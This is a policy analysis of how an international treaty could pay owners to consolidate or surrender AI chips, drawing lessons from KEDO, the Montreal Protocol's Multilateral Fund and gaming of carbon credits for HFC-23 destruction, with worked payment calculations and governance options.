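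It is hard to imagine a parliament voting to help pay for consolidating American chips, because taxpayers in Nigeria or Italy would be sending money to some of the richest companies in the world for agreeing not to do something dangerous. The United States would also have the strongest incentive of any country to exaggerate its reluctance. If it feared superintelligence enough to propose a treaty, other governments would reasonably conclude that it would sign without being paid.

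Many American voters might object too, since the current political debate over AI is about how much AI companies should pay the public. In July Trump hinted that the companies could make a public "contribution" (Chow 2026, *Trump hints at public 'contribution' from US AI firms, sparking speculation*). In the November midterms, anger over data centers and electricity prices helped elect many Democrats who had promised to clamp down on the industry. OpenAI soon announced a "community compact" for its data centers, which Combs (2026) linked to the election result in *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*.

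#### Each government paying its own owners

Governments could avoid all international transfers by following the Chemical Weapons Convention's possessor-pays rule, under which each country would cover the cost of consolidating its own chips. Their courts and tax systems can already value property and settle claims. American owners might have a constitutional right to payment even if voters opposed paying them, and Congress could recover the cost through a levy on the industry.

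Many poorer countries could afford this as well. The $2.8 billion for small clusters averages about $15 million for each of roughly 190 countries, and a country with a single 16-chip university cluster would owe its owner no more than $500,000. The greater difficulty is that a government that doubts the danger has no reason to spend even a small sum, or to risk a dispute with its universities and companies. If it ordered consolidation without paying, owners would have a reason to hide their chips. Most governments could therefore pay for their own countries' chips under possessor pays, with a fund for those that were poor or unconvinced.

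### KEDO: sharing the price of a nuclear freeze

In the 1990s, a group of countries shared the cost of paying another country to give up a dangerous technology. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the dispute nearly led to war. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle its graphite-moderated reactors and related plants, which could supply plutonium for weapons. In return, the United States promised two light-water reactors, whose waste is harder to use in weapons, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished.

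The reactors would cost an estimated $4.6 billion, more than Washington was willing to pay alone. In March 1995 the United States, South Korea and Japan founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to build them and share the cost. *KEDO* (Aoki 2017) describes how the cost was divided.

| Payer | Contribution |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 70 percent of the reactors, about $3.2 billion |
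| Japan | 116.5 billion yen for the reactors, about $1 billion |
| United States | Much of the fuel oil |
| European Union | $15 million a year for five years, with a seat on the board |
| Not covered | About $0.4 billion of the reactors and part of the fuel oil |

The countries closest to North Korea paid the most. Much of the money returned to their economies, because South Korean and Japanese factories received virtually all of the construction spending, according to 38 North's *KEDO* (2021), an account from inside the organization. South Korea's state power company won the contract for the reactors. The reactors were formally an interest-free loan that North Korea was to repay over 20 years, but some KEDO members doubted that it ever would.

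Sharing the cost helped each government persuade its own legislature. American officials told Congress that South Korea and Japan were paying most of the cost, and Japan's foreign ministry also thought wider participation would help its case at home. South Korea preferred a small group of decision-makers because it was paying the most.

The American share was the smallest of the three founders' shares but caused the most trouble. In January 1995 the secretary of state told Congress to expect a cost of $20 million to $30 million a year. Republicans, most of whom opposed the deal, had just won control of both houses. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin 2005), a report for Congress, puts American aid to North Korea since 1995 at more than $1 billion, about 40 percent of it energy aid through KEDO. That energy aid averaged roughly $50 million a year over the eight years of oil deliveries,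 about twice the estimate. Oil shipments were often late, and Japan had to put money into an account that KEDO could draw on while it waited for other contributions.

Progress on the reactors was also slow. KEDO had to build a port, roads and housing before it could start on the reactors themselves, and workers poured the first reactor's concrete only in August 2002. By then President George W. Bush, who was skeptical of the deal, had taken office. Later that year the United States confronted North Korea over a secret uranium enrichment program, and KEDO's board suspended the oil shipments from December. North Korea expelled the international inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its frozen plant. KEDO stopped construction in December 2003 and ended the project on 31 May 2006, according to its own history. According to the account in 38 North,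 a statement from Washington caught the organization unprepared, with workers still at the site.

KEDO financed a freeze of known plutonium facilities for about eight years under inspection, but it did not stop a program that inspectors were not monitoring. A chip buy-out could be finished in months, unlike the reactors KEDO promised, so fewer elections would fall between the promise and the payment. Promises of compute or shared facilities would last for years, so a change of government could still put them at risk.

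### Alternatives to cash

#### Refusing to trade

Besides providing funding, the Montreal Protocol banned members from trading the restricted chemicals, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that as more countries joined, the market shrank for those that had not.

Sanctions are often poor threats because they also hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade was believable because of leakage, the risk that production would move to countries outside the treaty. This risk gave members that had given up the chemicals their own reason to restrict trade. The treaty also threatened restrictions on goods made using the chemicals, but members never had to impose them. In Barrett's view, the Multilateral Fund made the threat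 fair, because without it some countries would have been punished for refusing to pay for a benefit they did not value.

The same reasoning applies to AI chips. Inspectors could not reach chips sold to a country outside a treaty, so members would want to stop such sales even at some cost to their own industries. Denying chips should also be easier than denying nuclear equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that each type of nuclear equipment under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. It proposes that only countries with certified AI regulation should be able to import advanced chips. MIRI goes further and proposes import bans on AI services from countries outside a treaty and, in extreme cases, sabotage of prohibited projects.

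A sanction can replace part of a payment. The country in the first example needed at least $2 billion to join. If staying out would cost it $1.5 billion in lost access to chips, it would need only $0.5 billion, and if the loss were $2 billion, it would need no payment.

Denying a country new chips has less effect on the ones it already has. MIRI expects those to wear out or become obsolete, but that takes years, and consolidation is meant to bring existing chips under control quickly. Paying for existing chips and denying new ones would therefore work well together. A country could hand over its clusters now for compensation, or keep them and be unable to replace them.

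The threat of being cut off from chip supplies would be weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. American companies design most AI chips, so nobody could easily cut the United States off. China already faces restrictions and is building its own supply chain. Other suppliers, especially Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, would also have to take part, and their companies would lose sales.

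#### Access to compute

A treaty could instead offer benefits to countries that join. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three kinds: resources for developing AI (such as compute), access to finished AI systems, and a share of the profits. They think leading AI states might offer these out of self-interest, to win partners and encourage other countries to follow safety rules.

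Guaranteed compute would suit a university better than cash, but it would not necessarily cost the payer less. Small clusters outside the United States and China might hold 180,000 H100-equivalents. If their owners used them half the time, replacing that use at an assumed $3 per chip-hour would cost about $2.4 billion a year. Over the chips' remaining two and a half years of working life, the total would be about $5.9 billion, twice the cost of buying them. A cloud company would spend less than the rental price to provide the compute, and much less if it could use the surrendered chips.

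In-kind offers have a political advantage because the money would go to companies in the paying country, as it did under KEDO. Remote access to data centers in the United States would also fit Trump's wish to keep data centers there.

Recipients would have reason to be wary, because powerful countries could use access to coerce them, as Dennis and colleagues warn. A government that had given up its own chips would have little protection if its supplier cut it off. KEDO's fuel oil shipments stopped within weeks of the board's decision. Sharing powerful systems more widely could also increase the danger the treaty is meant to reduce, unless inspectors could monitor how recipients used them. And if China's open-source network gave developing countries useful AI without asking them to give up any chips, the treaty's offer would appeal to them less.

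### What the fall in climate pledges suggests

A chip fund would be looking for donors at a bad time. According to *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026), public climate finance pledged to developing countries fell from about $40 billion a year to $11.7 billion. Most of the old pledges expired in 2025, and only five countries have announced new multi-year ones. Britain is the only major donor among them. The United States has withdrawn from international climate efforts. Experts told Gabbatiss that global conflict, tight budgets and the rise of the far right were making it harder for governments to promise money.

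Some of this fall may be temporary, because Germany, France and Japan have not yet set out their plans, and some countries have given more than they pledged in the past. But actual aid has fallen too, with total official development assistance dropping by 23.3 percent in 2025, the largest one-year fall on record, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026). New contributions to the Multilateral Fund, which has a much better payment record than most climate funds, will fall by about a third in 2027–2029.

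The comparison with climate funding is least useful for the United States and China. Climate money comes mainly from foreign-aid budgets and pays for benefits that arrive slowly, while Nunn–Lugar used the defense budget to deal with missiles that had been aimed at the United States. A government that saw unmonitored chips as a similar threat could treat compensation as defense spending. Compensating third countries for their small clusters would be a one-time cost of $2.8 billion, about a quarter of a year's climate pledges at the new level. Buying out all the chips in those countries would cost $90 billion, or nearly eight years of those pledges, and no recent aid program suggests that donors would pay that much.

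A security motive would not guarantee payment either. North Korea's nuclear program threatened American allies and troops, yet Congress resisted paying for fuel oil. Tight budgets and hostility to foreign spending would affect a chip fund whatever its purpose. European governments and Japan would probably ask why they should pay when the United States and China own most of the chips. Unless they feared superintelligence themselves, they would probably treat the fund as another request for aid.

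## What payment rules would stop the fund from being exploited?

A chip fund would need to fix its prices and its cut-off date before owners could react to them, and it should never pay more for a chip than it is worth. A carbon market in the 2000s broke both rules. It paid chemical factories far more to destroy a waste gas than it cost them to do so, and some factories seem to have made extra gas to collect more payments.

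### How factories earned money from a waste gas

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, let projects in developing countries earn credits for cutting emissions and sell them to governments and companies in developed countries. The buyers used the credits to meet their own climate obligations. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in another gas.

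Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a little HFC-23, which the CDM counted as 11,700 times as harmful as carbon dioxide. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that destroying the gas cost less than €1 per credit, while credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008.

Suppose a factory made 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and 3 percent as much HFC-23 as a byproduct. Destroying those 300 tonnes of HFC-23 would cost at most €3.5 million and earn 3.5 million credits, worth €35 million at an assumed €10 each. If engineers cut the byproduct rate to 1.1 percent, the factory would lose about €22 million a year in credit revenue.

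Regulators had foreseen some of this. They limited credits to each factory's highest annual output between 2000 and 2004. They also capped the credited waste ratio, the amount of HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22, at 3 percent or the factory's lowest ratio in those years, whichever was lower.

Factories treated the caps as targets. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a campaign group's request for new rules, drew on 163 monitoring reports. Most factories kept their waste ratio at or just above the highest level that earned credits, although their ratios had varied much more before the scheme. Two factories had far lower ratios in periods when they could earn nothing, one of them at 1.1 percent. Another made a steady 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its annual cap, then cut back or stopped until the first day of the next crediting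 year.

According to the CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*, the allegations were correct for some factories, but others did the opposite. Fourteen of the 19 factories had their highest output in the last year that counted toward the cap. Their owners may have raised output to earn more credits later, or demand may have been growing. The panel also noted that the rules did not stop operators from measuring the gas several times and choosing the most favorable result.

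In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) studied two Russian factories that earned credits under a sister scheme. The factories' waste gases increased dramatically between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) reached a milder conclusion about the CDM in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*. They compared the credits of 12 projects with estimates of what the factories would have emitted otherwise. In their middle scenario, the factories received credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would not have emitted anyway, about 14 percent of the total. But they also destroyed 5,941 tonnes without credit, because the caps stayed fixed while output would have grown. The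 two errors almost cancel, though this scenario relies on one expert's view of how fast a factory would grow. Under the other growth assumptions, the net effect ranges from adding about 118 million tonnes of emissions to avoiding 503 million tonnes, measured in carbon dioxide equivalent.

Such errors can cancel out in their effect on the atmosphere but not in a chip fund, because an owner who receives too much keeps the money and one who receives too little has a reason to hide chips. Even if the credits were accurate on average, buyers paid far more than the work cost. By July 2015 the CDM had issued 540 million credits to HFC-23 projects, about a third of its total. At €10 each, they would have brought in €5.4 billion, more than the Multilateral Fund approved for all its projects in 35 years.

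#### What regulators changed

In 2011 the CDM's board considered tighter rules. According to CDM Watch (2011), later renamed Carbon Market Watch, the proposal lowered the cap on the waste ratio from 3 percent to either 1 or 1.4 percent and used average past output instead of the highest. The new rules set the ratio at 1 percent but did not apply to crediting periods that had already begun, as critics complained in PR Newswire's *Massive climate subsidies to super greenhouse gas industry to continue*. At the same meeting the board renewed a project in Ulsan, South Korea, on the old terms, which allowed it up to 4.3 million credits in less than two years.

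The European Union banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market starting in 2013. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) argued that the host countries were mostly advanced enough to pay for such cheap reductions themselves, and that past revenue should cover the cost.

The ban stopped the overpayment but removed the factories' reason to keep destroying the gas. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the factories would emit 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if they left the scheme. China later made destruction compulsory. Companies there must pause production when their destruction and storage equipment is out of order, according to IGSD (2024).

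Even so, *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) used atmospheric measurements to estimate that global emissions in 2023 were five times what countries had reported for 2021. The Ozone Secretariat said in November 2026 that the gap remained unexplained. A chip fund that paid owners every year for good behavior would face the same danger, because owners might stop complying when the money ran out. Buying a chip once and destroying it avoids that problem.

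### Buying chips to be paid for them

The CDM's crediting rules for HFC-23 became public in 2003 but counted output through 2004, so managers had time to increase production. Munnings and colleagues conclude that regulators should not announce a scheme while owners can still change the numbers that determine their payments.

A chip fund could refuse to compensate owners for chips bought after a set date, as the Multilateral Fund does with factory equipment. The date would have to be no later than the day governments first announced they were discussing compensation. Chip makers' sales records, matched by serial number, would be better proof of the purchase date than invoices, which are easy to backdate.

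The fund should also pay only for clusters that were above the treaty's threshold on the cut-off date. Otherwise, an owner with 12 H100s could buy five more to cross the threshold and qualify for a buy-out.

An early cut-off date would hurt honest buyers. Because so many chips are new, a cut-off one year before the treaty took effect would exclude more than half of all compute. The fund could reduce this harm by paying to move newer chips into shared facilities while their owners keep ownership.

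The date also has to be believable. Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, explains why a threat not to pay may fail. Applied to chips, the argument runs as follows:

1. A company considers buying a cluster that would lose $2 million without compensation and make $3 million with it.
2. The fund announces that it will not pay for new clusters.
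3. The company buys the cluster anyway. The fund now has to choose between paying $5 million and leaving the chips unmonitored. If it values control of the chips at $10 million, it pays.
4. The company foresaw this, which is why it bought the chips.

Calel finds that repeating the game does not help, because owners do best by always going ahead. Schneider's proposal to give credits for only part of the destroyed gas would not remove the problem either. Calel would prefer a regulator that can credibly commit to refusing or, failing that, direct payment through a multilateral fund.

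Member governments of a chip treaty could order owners to consolidate their chips without payment, whereas the CDM could not order a factory to burn its gas. The fund could therefore refuse to pay without leaving the chips unmonitored. Refusing would be harder with a country that has not yet joined, because it could make payment for its newest chips a condition of joining.

### Paying too much for old or broken chips

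A fixed price per H100-equivalent would be quick to apply. The Montreal Protocol's parties considered a similar shortcut in the mid-1990s. They asked the Executive Committee to take account of a recommendation for cost norms based on model projects, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

But a single price would overpay for old chips. Suppose a chip a third as fast as an H100 sells second-hand for $2,000. At $15,625 per H100-equivalent, half the purchase price used in the earlier calculations, the fund would pay about $5,200 for it. Traders would collect old chips to sell to the fund, much as the factories ran their processes to earn more credits.

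Paying by age as well as speed would avoid most of this. Assuming the same five-year depreciation as in the earlier calculations, the fund would pay $18,750 for a two-year-old H100. It could publish a list of prices by model and year, so owners would not need to have each chip valued.

If scarcity pushed the price of used H100s to $25,000, owners would make more by selling them to a country outside the treaty before it took effect. The fund could update its price list to follow the market, but only up to the cut-off date, because the prospect of a buy-out could itself push prices up.

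The fund would need a separate price for broken chips, high enough to discourage secret repairs but too low to reward people for collecting scrap. Ten percent of the purchase price, or $3,125 for an H100, might be enough. Inspectors would have to test the chips, since owners might disable working ones if the scrap price exceeded the chips' value. If chips lost their value evenly over five years, the scrap price would exceed it after four and a half years.

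### Paying twice for the same chip

European governments were paying into the Multilateral Fund to end HCFC-22 production while carbon credits rewarded factories for continuing it. The European Commission gave this contradiction as one reason for its ban on the credits. A chip owner could profit from two schemes more directly by taking compensation from a national government and then applying to the fund.

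The fund could accept only one claim per serial number and deduct whatever the owner had already received. A payment would settle all claims to the chip, including any by lenders who held it as collateral. The treaty's chip register would already include serial numbers where available, so the extra cost would be modest. Cash grants would be easy to find this way, but cheap electricity or tax relief from the owner's government would be much harder to trace and value.

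Governments can also tax the fund's payments. China taxed revenue from HFC-23 credits at 65 percent, which left the factories with less of the overpayment. If a chip fund paid only fair value, a tax that high would leave owners with about a third of what their chips were worth and a good reason not to declare them. The fund could require tax exemption, as the United States did for its disarmament aid to Russia.

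### Paying rich foreign parents

The Multilateral Fund reduces its grants in proportion to foreign ownership, and a chip fund could do the same for shareholders from rich countries. If it based the reduction on ownership at the cut-off date, an American parent company could not avoid the cut by transferring its shares to a local partner just before applying.

Even after the deduction, the owners it was meant to exclude can still receive part of the payment. Suppose a company is 40 percent American-owned and the fund reduces its payment from $10 million to $6 million. If the company divides the $6 million among all its owners in proportion to their shares, the Americans receive $2.4 million and the local owners, for whom the full $6 million was meant, receive only $3.6 million. To prevent this, the fund would have to pay local shareholders directly or require the company to pass the money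 on to them. Either method needs reliable ownership records, which are often missing when a company belongs to a chain of holding companies.

### Smuggled chips

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. That is about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. The group supports a law that would require chips to report their location. The law could help with new chips, but owners of smuggled ones have a strong reason to keep them offline.

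An owner who expects prosecution will not register chips for compensation. The fund could offer a one-time amnesty and buy smuggled chips without asking how the owner got them. The price needed to persuade an owner falls as the risk of discovery rises. If a chip is worth V to its owner, the chance of discovery is q, and discovery means losing the chip and paying a fine F, then keeping it is worth (1 – q) × V – q × F, and the fund would have to offer more than that.

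If a two-year-old H100 is worth $18,750 and the fine for hiding it is $5,000, a hidden chip is worth $11,625 to its owner when the chance of discovery is 30 percent, and $4,500 when it is 60 percent. An amnesty payment of half the normal price, $9,375, would be enough once owners thought the chance of discovery was above about 40 percent. Better inspections would therefore make the amnesty cheaper.

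A half-price offer would also leave most buyers of smuggled chips with a loss, which matters because an amnesty can encourage more smuggling. The fund would have to exclude chips that left the factory after the cut-off date. Manufacturers could confirm the date from a serial number without learning who held the chip. But the fund could not check for foreign ownership, theft or earlier compensation without asking questions it had promised not to ask. An amnesty without payment would be easier to defend in Congress. Owners could still use their chips in a monitored facility, though some would prefer to stay hidden.

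### A state that takes the money and leaves

A government could accept compensation for its chip owners and then withdraw from the treaty. If the fund bought the chips and removed them from the country or destroyed them, the government would have no chips to take back. The danger is greater for chips kept in a shared facility inside the country, because the government could seize the whole building.

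A chip fund could copy the terms for closing Russia's CFC plants, under which donors held back most of the money until inspections were complete and could reclaim it if production resumed. In 2009, 18 years after the Multilateral Fund began, its committee was still working out penalty clauses and how to tie instalments to progress, according to UNEP, so a chip fund would do better to write these terms into its treaty.

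Holding back money protects the fund but leaves the owner at risk of not being paid. With escrow, a bank would receive the full price before the owner gave up any chips and release it once inspectors confirmed that the chips had been removed. The owner would not depend on the next round of contributions, and the government could not spend the money first. However, donors would have to provide all the money at the start.

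Requiring repayment is the weakest of these protections, since a government that has just left a treaty is unlikely to pay what it owes under it. Members could refuse to sell it chips until it paid, but they would probably refuse anyway once it had left.

### One owner's claim

Suppose a cloud company in a country outside the United States and China owns a cluster of 1,000 H100s. An American company holds 40 percent of the cloud company's shares. The country's government cannot secure the building, and the cloud company agrees to sell its eligible chips.

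The company bought 800 of the chips two years before the treaty, and 80 of those no longer work. It bought the other 200 after the cut-off date. It keeps those 200 chips and moves them to a shared facility, and the fund pays $1,000 per chip for transport.

| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price of the whole cluster | 1,000 × $31,250 | $31.25 million |
| Chips bought after the cut-off date | 200 × $31,250 | –$6.25 million |
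| Transport for those chips | 200 × $1,000 | +$0.20 million |
| Two years' loss of value on working chips | 720 × $31,250 × 40% | –$9.00 million |
| Reduction to scrap price for broken chips | 80 × $31,250 × 90% | –$2.25 million |
| Subtotal | | $13.95 million |
| American ownership | $13.95 million × 40% | –$5.58 million |
| Payment | | $8.37 million |

The fund pays 27 percent of the original price. Local shareholders receive their full share of what the rules allow if the fund pays them directly, but only about $5 million if it pays the company. The American shareholder would have to seek the missing $5.58 million from its own government, or from the host government under an investment treaty.

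If 100 of the working chips had been smuggled and the fund bought those at half price, the payment would fall by $562,500, to $7.81 million. If the government had already paid the company $5 million, the fund would reimburse the government and pay the remaining $3.37 million to the local owners. Without that rule, the company and its local owners would collect $13.37 million in total.

The order of the deductions also matters. If the fund subtracted the $5 million before applying the ownership rule's 40 percent reduction, its total would be $10.37 million instead of $8.37 million, because it would not deduct the rich parent's share of the government's payment.

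### Paying within 120 days

The Multilateral Fund's early pace would be far too slow for the MIRI draft agreement's 120-day deadline. According to GAO's *International Environment* (1997), the Fund had approved 1,537 projects by the end of 1996, its sixth year, but only 45 percent were complete. It had paid out $197 million of the $485 million it had approved. Some recipients tried to renegotiate after approval, and some companies needed more time to arrange financing.

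An estimated 180,000 H100-equivalents are in small clusters outside the United States and China. If those clusters averaged 100 H100-equivalents each, the chip fund would receive 1,800 claims. At the Multilateral Fund's early rate of about 256 approvals a year, approving them would take about seven years. Chip claims should be simpler than factory conversions, especially with a price list, but the fund would still need a way to pay claims before it had finished checking them.

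| Method | How long the owner waits | Who carries the risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund approves each claim before paying | Possibly years | The owner | Owners have a reason to hide chips |
| The government pays, and the fund reimburses it later | Weeks | The government | Poor or doubtful governments may not pay |
| The fund advances part of the price and settles later | Weeks | The fund | Overpayments are hard to recover |

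Advance payment by governments fits the deadline best, but officials who expect a foreign fund to cover the bill have little reason to question a generous valuation. The fund could reimburse only 90 percent of the listed price. In the example, the government would pay $837,000 of the $8.37 million itself, which would give it a reason to check the claim.

Waiting for reimbursement is expensive for a poor country. If it borrowed $8.37 million at 10 percent simple interest and waited three years to be reimbursed, it would owe another $2.5 million. The fund should therefore pay the interest, or lend such governments the money at the start. If every government outside the United States and China paid first and borrowed at 4 percent, three years of interest on the $2.8 billion for small clusters would come to about $340 million.

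Donors would have to provide cash early. The Montreal Protocol lets donors pay with promissory notes, which the Fund usually cashed in six equal payments over three years, according to GAO. GAO estimated that paying this way could save the United States $2 million to $3 million on each annual contribution. On the same six-payment schedule, a $2.8 billion chip fund would receive about $470 million every six months, far less than it would owe by day 120. It could borrow against the notes if lenders trusted the donors.

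### Who would decide claims

A chip fund could copy the Multilateral Fund's balance between donors and recipients, or leave decisions to the US–Chinese Council in the MIRI draft agreement, where both countries have a veto. The draft does not say who would decide compensation claims, but Scher and colleagues argue that having few decision-makers makes the agreement more responsive.

Two governments on good terms could agree faster than 14, but either could also block payments to owners in a country it was quarreling with, or delay every claim to gain something elsewhere. Owners in third countries, who would receive most of the money from a fund for chips abroad, would not be represented. Balanced voting would make it harder to deny them payment, but it would also make the rules easier to loosen, because half the members would come from countries that benefit. The Multilateral Fund's late cut-off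 dates for HFC equipment show how generous such rules can become.

A veto would help with the problem Calel describes, because owners would be less likely to expect an exception to the cut-off date if either power could block it. But a veto over ordinary claims would do harm, because owners who had followed every rule could still go unpaid.

Technical staff at a chip fund could approve, without a vote, claims that matched the price list, and a committee with equal numbers of payers and recipients could hear appeals. The United States and China could keep a veto over exceptions to the rules and over the total budget, as long as the budget had to cover every claim the rules allowed. Otherwise, either government could block payments to owners by refusing to fund them.
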